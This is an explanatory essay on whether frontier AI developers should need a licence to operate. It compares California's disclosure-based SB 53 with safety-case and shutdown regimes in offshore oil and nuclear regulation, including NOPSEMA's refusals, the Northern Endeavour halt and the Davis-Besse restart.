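# Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Without a Licence to Operate

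## What a licence to operate is, and what AI safety frameworks are

A licence to operate is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which an authority can refuse, make conditional, suspend or revoke. Operators or makers of nuclear reactors, offshore oil platforms, new aircraft types and new medicines need one. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in them and what it does about the risks it finds. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but no American statute requires them to get official permission before training or releasing a model.

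### The legal default

American administrative law counts certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licences. Whatever the name, the test in *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) is whether an agency, acting under a statute and subject to court review, uses its discretion to permit something the statute otherwise prohibits. A licence is distinctive mainly because the activity is prohibited until an official permits it.

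The applicant has the burden of proof. It must show that its reactor is safe enough, with evidence gathered at its own expense, and the regulator does not have to show that the reactor is dangerous. The applicant also earns no revenue from the reactor while officials review the plan, which gives it a reason to file a good plan the first time and a reason to pressure the reviewers. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI much as the US government certifies aircraft. Under some versions of the proposal, the need for approval would extend to development, so a firm could not build a product until a regulator approved it.

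Biber and Ruhl describe permits as barriers to entry, because much of the paperwork and legal expense is fixed and weighs most on small firms, while a company that already holds a permit finds the next one easier to get. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, favours licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), but warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of AI companies. The law professor Richard Epstein objected to the discretion itself, which he called an "enormous power in the state". Biber and Ruhl accept that description in their reply to him in the full-length version of *The Permit Power Revisited*.

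They advise that case-by-case permission is worthwhile when the possible harm or benefit is large and examining the individual case can change it. The second condition is the difficult one for AI, because a licence does little more than cause delay if an official cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Smith conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy.

### Regulating without a licence

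Under a notification system, the operator tells the authority what it plans and may go ahead unless the authority objects. Biber and Ruhl call this end of the spectrum "permitted until prohibited". The regulator can still say no, but it has to notice the problem and act before the operator starts.

American drug law once let a new drug go on sale unless the regulator objected, and now requires the regulator's approval first. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and in 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Under that law, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative.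 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the agency, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin, despite intense pressure from the company. About a year later foreign health officials linked the drug to severe birth defects. If the agency had not acted within the 60 days, the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress removed that risk by requiring the agency to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

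While its application was pending, the company distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 patients in the United States without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects there. The requirement for approval before sale did not prevent this earlier distribution. Similarly, a licence required only for releasing an AI model would not cover the developer's own use of the model before release.

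Under a duty of care, the law sets a standard of conduct, such as taking reasonable precautions, and leaves the operator to decide how to meet it. The operator does not have to file a plan or wait for approval, and courts or inspectors usually examine its decision after something has gone wrong. This approach suits harms that are frequent, limited and possible to compensate. Smith prefers a licence because the harms from some advanced AI could be too severe for a rule that applies only once they have occurred.

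A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish something or report it to the state, where the activity itself needs no permission. The deadline may fall before the activity starts. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to post a report on a new frontier model before they make it available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. The state does not have to approve the report.

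Four questions separate these designs better than their names do:

1. May the operator start if the regulator stays silent?
2. Can the regulator reject the plan?
3. Can the regulator stop the activity once it is under way?
4. After a stop, who decides on a restart?

| Design | Start on silence? | Reject the plan? | Stop the activity? | Who decides on a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No | Yes | Usually, by suspending or revoking permission | Usually the regulator |
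| Notification with a power to prohibit | Yes | Yes, by prohibiting the activity | Yes, if the power lasts beyond the notice period | Depends on the terms of the order |
| Duty of care | Yes | No plan to reject | Through a court or an inspector, usually after a breach | The operator, unless an order provides otherwise |
| Disclosure duty | Yes, after publishing | Only for missing content | Not under the duty itself | The operator |

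Actual laws mix these types. British operators of sites that hold dangerous substances need no consent, but they must keep a written major accident prevention policy, as Oil & Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents* notes, and inspectors can still prohibit a site from running. The restart question is easy to overlook because it arises only after something has gone wrong. British nuclear law settles it in advance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can direct a licensee not to continue with an activity, which can then resume only with the regulator's formal consent.

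### What a frontier model is, and the stages of its life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers have mostly defined these models by the amount of computation used to train them, because they need a measurable criterion. California's SB 53 covers models that developers train on broad data, for a wide range of tasks, with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that the total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵, and its AI Office can also designate models below it.

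CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, reports estimates from May 2026 that three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. A model can therefore lead the field and fall outside California's definition. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

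Developers train a model on thousands of specialised chips. The model starts as random numbers. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, developers reward it for doing tasks well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. This stage can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital gives Anthropic's figures for three successive Claude models that had nearly identical pretraining scores but reached 130, 133 and 140 points on the company's index of capabilities. A regulator who examined the models only at the end of pretraining would have missed the difference. Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough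 hardware can run the model.

Internal use comes next and often overlaps with training. Staff and automated agents run the model inside the company before any customer sees it. This was once a short testing period, but it is now a large part of what a frontier model is for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems.

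The developer may then offer hosted access, in which customers send requests over the internet to a model that stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can monitor the traffic, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Or it may release the weights for anyone to download and modify, in which case copies spread and the developer cannot recall them.

Whether to require a licence and where in this sequence to require it are separate choices. Smith sketches a regime with three licences, for the data centre, training and deployment. He argues against licensing deployment alone because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster long before the developer applies to release it.

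### What safety frameworks contain, and where they came from

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, and *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. The companies also began to write rules for themselves that year. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. The central commitment in both was that if tests show a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers, eventually 20 of them, promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

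The frameworks now follow a common pattern. Developers name the severe harms that concern them, usually help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. They explain how they test for the relevant abilities, what results trigger action, which safeguards follow, and how they protect the model weights from theft. Many also describe the role of outside evaluators, though what outsiders can tell the public varies. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

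The safety case that an offshore operator submits is an argument, with evidence, that one particular installation is safe enough to run. A framework is closer to a company's standing procedure for judging for itself whether its models are safe enough.

Lawmakers turned to safety frameworks after a stricter Californian bill failed in 2024. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how to comply with the AI Act, have had to keep frameworks since August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027. By June 2026, Illinois had approved a similar bill that also requires outside evaluation. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. In effect, the companies had already written much of the text.

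*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a large developer's commitments in its framework now bind it under California law, with a penalty of up to one million dollars for each violation. The harms in question must meet a high threshold, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The statute, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), also openly relies on developers' own conduct, and states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

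### A weak plan on Monday, a start on Friday

Suppose a company files a poor plan on Monday and wants to launch on Friday. The plan commits the company to test for dangerous capabilities "as appropriate". It sets no threshold at which a result would matter and names nobody with the authority to call off the launch.

Under a licence requirement, a company cannot start operating until an official approves its plan. The official does not have to prove that the plan would cause harm. She can return it with a list of what is missing, which delays the company, perhaps by a month. If she is too overworked to read the plan, the company still has to wait, even if the plan is good. If the company starts anyway, the case against it is simple because starting without permission is an offence.

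Under notification, the same official has until Friday to find the flaw and issue a prohibition. If she is too overworked to do so, the weak plan goes ahead.

Under a disclosure duty like California's, a company must publish its safety framework, and must publish a report on the model before customers get access, but it does not need approval to release the model. An official who finds the framework weak has no licence application to refuse. She can check whether the framework covers the topics the statute lists, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The state can also seek a penalty if the company later breaks its own commitments, but a commitment to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break. A company that promises specific tests at specific levels runs a greater legal risk, so the penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

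When a company publishes its safety plan, journalists, customers and its own engineers can criticise it, which may well lead to a better plan next year. But the criticism is unlikely to improve the plan before an imminent launch. For an AI developer, even changes made before launch come late, because the company has already trained the model and may have been running it internally for months.

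## How offshore regulators reject a safety plan

On 6 July 1988 leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 men died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A week later the government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard 1990).

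Cullen wanted operators to show in writing that their platforms were safe enough, and a single body to judge whether they had. Until then, British rules had mostly specified what equipment platforms must carry. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticised both the inspectors and Occidental, which ran Piper Alpha. It also reported that offshore safety would move to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already oversaw large industrial plants on land. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations (Barrell, 1992). The first regulations to require a safety case took effect on 31 May 1993, according to an HSE evaluation.

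### What the operator has to prove

The rules now in force are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator writes the safety case for a platform that produces oil or gas. The owner writes it for a mobile drilling rig or any other installation that does not produce. Either may hire consultants but keeps the legal duty.

Britain's offshore regulator is HSE acting jointly with the energy department's environmental arm. The operator of a new production platform sends the regulator a design notification while the design can still change, and has to address its comments in the safety case. The operator submits the full case at least six months before the platform starts operating. The owner of a mobile rig submits its case at least three months before bringing the rig into British waters to work. The regulator can agree to a shorter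 period.

In the safety case, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take measures to control them. It must also show that its management system can keep the platform within the law and that it has adequate arrangements for audit. British safety law generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

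The regulator accepts a safety case by telling the operator in writing that it is satisfied. It sets no passing score, so an assessor can reject a case that covers every required topic but does not persuade her.

A new platform may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, and running it anyway is a criminal offence. Assessors usually begin by sending questions, and the operator answers them or rewrites parts of the document. The regulator formally refuses the case only if a serious objection remains, and the operator can then submit an improved version.

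After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in its own safety case. SB 53 puts a similar duty on AI developers, but does not require a regulator to accept their plans first. Before making a material change, such as adding equipment that alters the risk of a major accident, an offshore operator must send the regulator a revised case at least three months ahead. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years.

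### Prohibition notices

An inspector can stop work on a platform even after the regulator has accepted its safety case. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which bars the activity until the company has dealt with the danger. The inspector does not need a court order or proof that the company broke a rule. The notice can take effect immediately. The company may appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

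The power to stop an installation is separate from the safety case. Inspectors can also stop work on a building site or in a factory whose owner never needed regulatory acceptance, and European law gives them a comparable power over chemical plants. Offshore regulators refuse safety cases and stop installations at very different rates.

### How often a regulator refuses

If a regulator accepted every safety case, the need for acceptance would add little except delay. Australia publishes enough figures to check. Its offshore regulator is the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority, known as NOPSEMA. By law an operator must satisfy it that the safety risks are under control before an activity starts. NOPSEMA's *2023-24 Annual Report* gives these totals for safety cases, including revisions of existing ones:

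| Financial year | Submitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 69 | 21 |
| 2020–21 | 77 | 6 |
| 2021–22 | 81 | 17 |
| 2022–23 | 102 | 20 |
| 2023–24 | 95 | 9 |

There were 73 rejections against 424 submissions, or about one in six. The yearly rate is approximate because officials may reject in July a case that arrived in May. The rate for calendar year 2025 was similar. NOPSEMA's quarterly tables show that it accepted 86% of 14 new safety cases and 82% of 99 revisions, which works out to 93 acceptances and 20 refusals. Its annual tables list 94 completed revisions instead of 99, which would reduce the refusals to 15. NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025* also gives 93 acceptances.

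Of the 20 refusals, two concerned new safety cases and 18 concerned revisions. When NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the earlier accepted case remains in force, so the operator can keep running the installation as before, without the change it wanted. This is one reason refusals are so common and cause so little disruption. Australian rules also require regular revisions. According to the explanatory text for the remade safety regulations on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), an operator must revise its case at the end of every five-year period after the first acceptance, even if it has revised the case in the meantime. It must also revise the case when it loses or removes a control measure that the case identified as critical to safety.

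Officials rarely act against an installation that is already running. From 2016 to 2025, the regulator NOPSEMA completed 884 assessments of safety cases, according to its annual tables. In the same period it issued 12 safety prohibition notices, asked for a revised safety case 11 times, and gave notice three times that it intended to withdraw its acceptance. Some of the prohibitions were narrow. Of the two in 2025, one suspended drilling because well-control equipment fell short of the standard in the installation's own safety case, and the other took degraded equipment out of service.

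NOPSEMA has legal time limits for its assessments, and its quarterly tables show that it met them for every safety case in 2025. But it regulates a small industry, which had nine floating production facilities and 34 platforms that year, and engineers have been assessing such installations for decades. Its record shows that a regulator can assess safety cases individually and on time where its assessors know what a bad case looks like.

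### Prelude: withholding a restart

Prelude is a 488-metre vessel that Shell uses to produce and liquefy natural gas off north-western Australia. At about 22:40 on 2 December 2021 it lost all power, and for three days the crew could not restore a reliable supply. The failures affected lighting, communications, drinking water, sewage treatment and the equipment for managing the gas on board. They also interfered with the means of evacuating people by helicopter or boat. Seven people needed treatment for heat-related conditions.

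Inspectors flew out on 8 December and concluded that Shell did not sufficiently understand the risks of its power system. NOPSEMA's *Direction* (2021), dated 23 December, required Shell to review the incidents and report its findings, then draw up a plan and schedule for corrective work. Before producing gas again, Shell had to demonstrate "to NOPSEMA's satisfaction" that the vessel could safely recover essential power after a failure. It had to send monthly progress updates from March 2022.

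The power failure had already shut Prelude down, but NOPSEMA took over the decision to restart it, which would otherwise have been Shell's. It also widened Shell's investigation. Shell had planned to look for the cause, but NOPSEMA objected that the plan did not cover the whole series of events or the risk of similar ones in future.

Deliberately breaching a direction of this kind can bring individuals up to five years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to 10,000 penalty units, or A$2.1 million at the value printed in the notice, plus up to a tenth of that for each further day. That would be a modest sum for Shell. The prison term probably matters more to the managers who would have to give the order to restart.

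NOPSEMA closed the direction on Friday 18 March 2022, twelve weeks after issuing it, which allowed Shell to restart production (Paul, 2022, *Shell Gets Approval to Restart Production from Prelude FLNG*). NOPSEMA's *Published directions and notices* lists the direction as "Complied with". Shell still had its own work to finish and had not given a date for resuming production. Electrical problems had already kept Prelude shut for 11 months in 2020, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NOPSEMA directs Prelude LNG to remain shut in*.

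### Northern Endeavour: a halt that the owner did not survive

The Northern Endeavour is a floating oil production vessel that operated about 550 kilometres off Darwin. Woodside, a large Australian producer, intended to stop production in the second half of 2016 and dismantle the field soon after. Instead it sold the vessel to Northern Oil and Gas Australia (NOGA), a new company whose only director thought the ageing field could still make money. A NOGA subsidiary held the petroleum title and hired a contractor, Upstream Production Solutions, to operate the vessel and hold its safety case.

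NOPSEMA took its first enforcement action three days after the subsidiary became titleholder, because it doubted the subsidiary's ability to respond to an oil spill. Corrosion was the longer-running problem. In March 2019 inspectors found 118 overdue work orders on the vessel's technical integrity. Temporary wraps had covered leaks or weak points in the firefighting foam pipes for at least three years. On 30 June and 4 July, corroded parts gave way and objects fell.

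On 10 July an inspector served a prohibition notice on the contractor, which had to stop production and clear out oil and gas that could escape if the structure failed. NOPSEMA's *Direction — section 574* (2019), dated 18 July, was addressed to the titleholder and set the conditions for restarting:

- complete the overdue work, or justify each delay with its own risk assessment;
- show that the maintenance system would prevent another backlog;
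- repair the foam system permanently;
- repair the corroded central walkway, cargo piping and main pipe rack to the standards in the vessel's safety case.

The prohibition did not cancel the vessel's accepted safety case, and NOPSEMA used the standards in it to decide how good the repairs had to be. A plan with specific engineering standards is therefore useful to a regulator long after its approval. The inspectors would have had much less to judge the repairs against if the plan had been full of phrases like "as appropriate".

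The companies could see what they had to do, and inspectors who visited between 10 and 13 September found considerable progress, but production was still at least six weeks away. On 18 September NOPSEMA decided to keep both orders in place. It also expected the companies to lobby ministers. *Northern Endeavour* (2019), a NOPSEMA briefing dated 19 September, gave ministers the reply that the independent regulator was dealing with the matter appropriately. NOGA's companies went into voluntary administration on 20 September and into liquidation on 7 February 2020.

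The regulator's halt and the owner's weak finances both contributed to NOGA's collapse. Steve Walker, whom the Australian government appointed to examine the collapse, found in *Review of the Circumstances that led to the Administration* (Walker, 2020) that NOGA had not made a net profit in any of the previous four financial years. The halt cut off the company's only source of income. By July 2019 it had used up its main credit facility, and a further loan in August paid for repairs and then ran out. A better-funded owner could have paid for six more weeks of work.

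Walker judged NOPSEMA's decisions well informed, though he thought better long-term planning of inspections might have resolved its concerns somewhat earlier. He was more critical of the rules for transferring petroleum titles, which in his view had let NOGA take over without adequate scrutiny. None of the controls on dismantling old installations covered the possibility that the titleholder might go into liquidation. The law required someone to assess the vessel's safety, but it did not ensure a proper check of whether the new owner could afford to keep it safe.

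The Australian government took control of the vessel and then decided to dismantle it and clean up the field. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the Northern Endeavour* describes a three-phase programme, and the department was still reporting on the first phase for the year to July 2025. Other oil and gas producers are paying for it through a levy of A$0.48 per barrel of oil equivalent, according to the department's *Offshore petroleum cost recovery levy*. The government gave no estimate of the total cost when it announced the levy, but analysts thought it could be well above an early figure of A$250 million, according to AOG Digital's *Australia's Oil Industry Slams 'Extreme' Levy for Timor Sea Field Decommissioning*. The liquidators have since taken the government to court with claims of more than a billion dollars, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Northern Endeavour*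 coverage in December 2025.

### Why a refusal seldom has to be final

NOPSEMA closed the direction against restarting the Northern Endeavour on 10 September 2020, listing the owner's liquidation as a reason in its register. That is an unusual way for a halt to end. In its 2019 briefing, the regulator described two other halts from the previous year. Production at the Montara oil field stopped on 14 November 2018 and resumed on 11 January 2019. At Ichthys, a large gas project run by the Japanese company Inpex, NOPSEMA ruled on 3 August 2018 that production could not begin because of an immediate threat to safety, and it began on 16 October. Like the halt at Prelude, both ended with permission to produce within about three months.

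Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and NOPSEMA chose the 2018 examples to show that its treatment of the Northern Endeavour was normal. In all four, the regulator objected to particular defects that the company could repair. Similarly, when officials reject a safety case, they give reasons, and the operator can resubmit it with the missing analysis. The operator loses time, and the cost of the delay depends heavily on its finances. Shell could wait twelve weeks, but NOGA needed oil revenue to pay for the repairs that would let it produce oil.

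A refusal can also be final when nobody knows how to repair the defect. Engineers can replace corroded steel and know how thick the new steel should be, so the Australian record offers little guidance on hazards that nobody knows how to fix or measure.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The United States tried a much broader halt after the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 workers. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. The order suspended work on 33 wells and stopped new permits. It applied to every company, whatever the condition of its rigs.

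Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the drilling industry, sued. On 22 June 2010, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman of the federal court in New Orleans issued a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. Federal law allowed the department to suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but a court could set aside a decision that was arbitrary. Feldman found that the moratorium was probably arbitrary because the department had not explained how the failure of one rig, for reasons investigators did not yet understand, showed that all the others were an immediate danger. He was also troubled that the department's safety report wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

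The ruling was preliminary and came from a single judge. He objected to the government's reasons for halting drilling across the industry, but did not say it could never do so. The government also had a serious argument. Until the cause of a rig's failure is known, nobody can tell which other rigs share the fault, and waiting for an answer means leaving them all running. An order against one operator avoids this problem only because inspectors have already found something wrong there, as they had with the corrosion on the Northern Endeavour.

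The moratorium also gave operators no way to earn an early release, so a company with well-maintained equipment had to wait as long as a careless one. After an appeals court declined to suspend the injunction, Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one on 12 July. He gave a longer explanation for it and based it on the type of equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water. He lifted it on 12 October, about seven weeks before it was due to expire, but each operator had to show that it met new safety rules before it could drill.

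## How nuclear regulators shut reactors and control their restart

Running a commercial power reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a reactor to shut down but rarely does. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, reports one order shutting an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years. Owners have sometimes shut down their reactors before an order arrived, and an owner that does so for safety reasons may need the NRC's consent to restart.

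### The licence and the powers behind it

To grant an operating licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. The company supplies the evidence, as an offshore operator does in a safety case. The licence also sets technical limits on how the plant may run. According to the campaign group NIRS, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had to begin shutting down within six hours of finding a reactor leak and reach cold shutdown within 30 hours. Such a condition can shut a reactor without an official's decision, but only after somebody finds the leak.

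When the NRC suspects a problem, it can require a licensee to answer questions in writing and under oath. If the problem may affect many plants, the NRC sends their owners a bulletin. Owners must reply completely and accurately, but they do not have to take any particular action.

In a confirmatory action letter, the NRC records what a reactor's owner has agreed to do, such as keeping the reactor shut until the agency consents to a restart. The letter is not an order. It has force mainly because the NRC could issue one if the owner broke the agreement.

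The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order. Under section 2.202 of its rules (eCFR), an order can take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee can demand a hearing and ask the hearing officers to lift the immediate effect. At that stage, they decide whether the NRC had adequate evidence, which is much less than proof. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to clarify who has the burden of proof in these challenges. Licensees have no right to a hearing over a demand for information, so the agency has a procedural reason to try letters and questions first.

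Once a reactor is running, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC, which has to justify stopping it. Much of the evidence it needs comes from the owner.

### Who approves a restart

After a long shutdown for safety reasons, the owner has to persuade the regulator again that the reactor is safe to run. The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, sets out the process, which can apply whether the owner shut the reactor down voluntarily or under an order. The head of the NRC's regional office decides to use the process, with the agreement of the official in charge of reactor regulation, and appoints a panel of about nine people, including the senior inspector stationed at the plant.

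The panel writes a restart checklist covering the problems that led to the shutdown and any sufficiently serious problems that inspectors find later. An outside evaluator examines the owner's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety ahead of output, and the panel assesses the evaluator's work. Inspectors check the repairs. When the checklist is complete, the panel makes a written recommendation and the regional head decides, with the agreement of two senior officials. If the commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may also have to approve the restart. The panel usually stays in place for three to six months after the restart.

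The manual also tells inspectors to watch the owner's other plants, because a company with an idle reactor may take money from the ones still running. It warns that a single case can strain all four of the NRC's regional offices.

### Davis-Besse: the order that stayed a draft

Davis-Besse's reactor vessel has a steel lid more than six inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and carry the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water in the vessel contains dilute boric acid and is under more than 2,000 pounds of pressure per square inch. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle, and the water would escape through the hole.

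In spring 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks of this kind. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of similar reactors. Owners of the most susceptible reactors were to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection requires a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor down to refuel at the end of March 2002.

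The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect cracks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three of those reactors had cracks running around the nozzle. FirstEnergy's inspections were incomplete. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), an analysis of internal NRC records by two critics of the agency, reports that FirstEnergy examined only 65% of the nozzles in 2000 and missed the same four nozzles in three successive inspections. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that leakage was likely.

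The plant's licence prohibited any leak through a nozzle, so a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown. The staff believed they could not order one based on leaks at other plants. They wanted direct proof, which only an inspection could provide, and the inspection required a shutdown. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff got around it by drafting an order on a different ground, that a potentially hazardous condition might exist at the plant.

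In late October managers also decided that the order would take effect on 31 December instead of immediately. One manager wrote in an email that the agency could justify shutting the plants that day, but it would "clearly be punitive" to leave a plant idle for a month while its owner waited for inspection equipment. Once the staff had accepted 31 December, they struggled to explain why a date in February would be unsafe.

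Even as a draft, the order had some effect. Dominion Energy, which had two reactors under the same pressure, agreed to shut both and inspect them before the end of the year. FirstEnergy held out. On 21 November the staff sent the draft order for Davis-Besse up to the commissioners, and a week later the NRC asked the company whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to:

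- stop by 16 February, about six weeks earlier than it had planned;
- run the reactor slightly cooler, at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, to slow the growth of cracks;
- put off maintenance on emergency cooling equipment;
- assign an operator to start a critical step in emergency cooling.

An NRC manager calculated how much running the reactor cooler and stopping it earlier would limit crack growth. He measured growth in months at the old temperature. Stopping on 31 December would allow one more month's growth, and stopping on 31 March would allow four. FirstEnergy's offer would allow 2.1, because the reactor would run for two and a half months with cracks growing at 0.84 times the old rate. He called it "a pretty good compromise". Gunter and Lochbaum objected that an immediate shutdown would have allowed less than one month's growth. They also pointed out that the "dedicated" operator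 was an unlicensed employee who kept his other duties.

The staff had a method for judging such requests, though the agency had designed it for licence amendments. It consisted of five safety principles, including that the plant should keep adequate safety margins and that any increase in risk should be small. According to a slide for the commissioners' assistants, which Gunter and Lochbaum reproduce, four of the five were probably not met. The estimated increase in the yearly risk of core damage ranged from about one in a million to one in 7,700. The plant's normal risk was about one in 15,000, so the increase might have been negligible or tripled the total. Some staff were uneasy about letting the plant run until February, but none told management that a nozzle was likely to break loose. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order.

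### What the delayed inspection found

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February. In March its workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid crystals and powder from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, roughly what the staff had predicted. They also found a hole the size of a pineapple, where leaking acid had eaten through the steel down to a stainless lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

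The corrosion had probably been going on for years at a licensed plant where the NRC kept resident inspectors. The inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and acid-clogged air filters, but did not realise what these meant. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less. It had also dropped its inspections of corrosion programmes in 2000, because inspectors rarely got round to them. The leak did not trigger the licence's automatic limit either. That limit was one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the hole was one-fortieth of that.

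The NRC also had bad information. In October 2001 FirstEnergy told the commissioners' assistants that it had checked all the nozzles, which was untrue. Years later the NRC (2006) reported that an investigation had found that 11 Davis-Besse employees had given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. The NRC also issued orders, effective immediately, against four former employees.

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. He thought the agency had informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, absolute proof of danger, when the legal test was only whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. The head of reactor regulation had told investigators that he never meant to issue the order, because he thought it lacked a legal basis, although the agency's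 lawyers had agreed to the order.

The commissioners rejected almost all of this. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that running the reactor until February posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks were within the predicted range. He had "no doubt" that the order would have been issued if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. He wrote that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about when the staff made it. The commissioners conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising.

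Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff had weighed the delay as if they were the only danger. Inspections are valuable partly because they can find problems nobody predicted. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had kept so little record of how it was made. GAO's outside consultants found the risk estimate so uncertain that its value was questionable. GAO recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough.

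An AI safety regulator could easily end up in the same position. If a model is already running, and the best evidence of danger would come from tests that can't be run while the developer is using it, a rule that requires proof of danger before a halt will rarely lead to one.

### Two years to a restart

After the hole was found, the burden of proof shifted to FirstEnergy. On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter, and one of the listed actions was to get the agency's approval before restarting the reactor. The NRC (2002) reminded the company of this in May. The agency did not need to order a shutdown because the reactor was already off.

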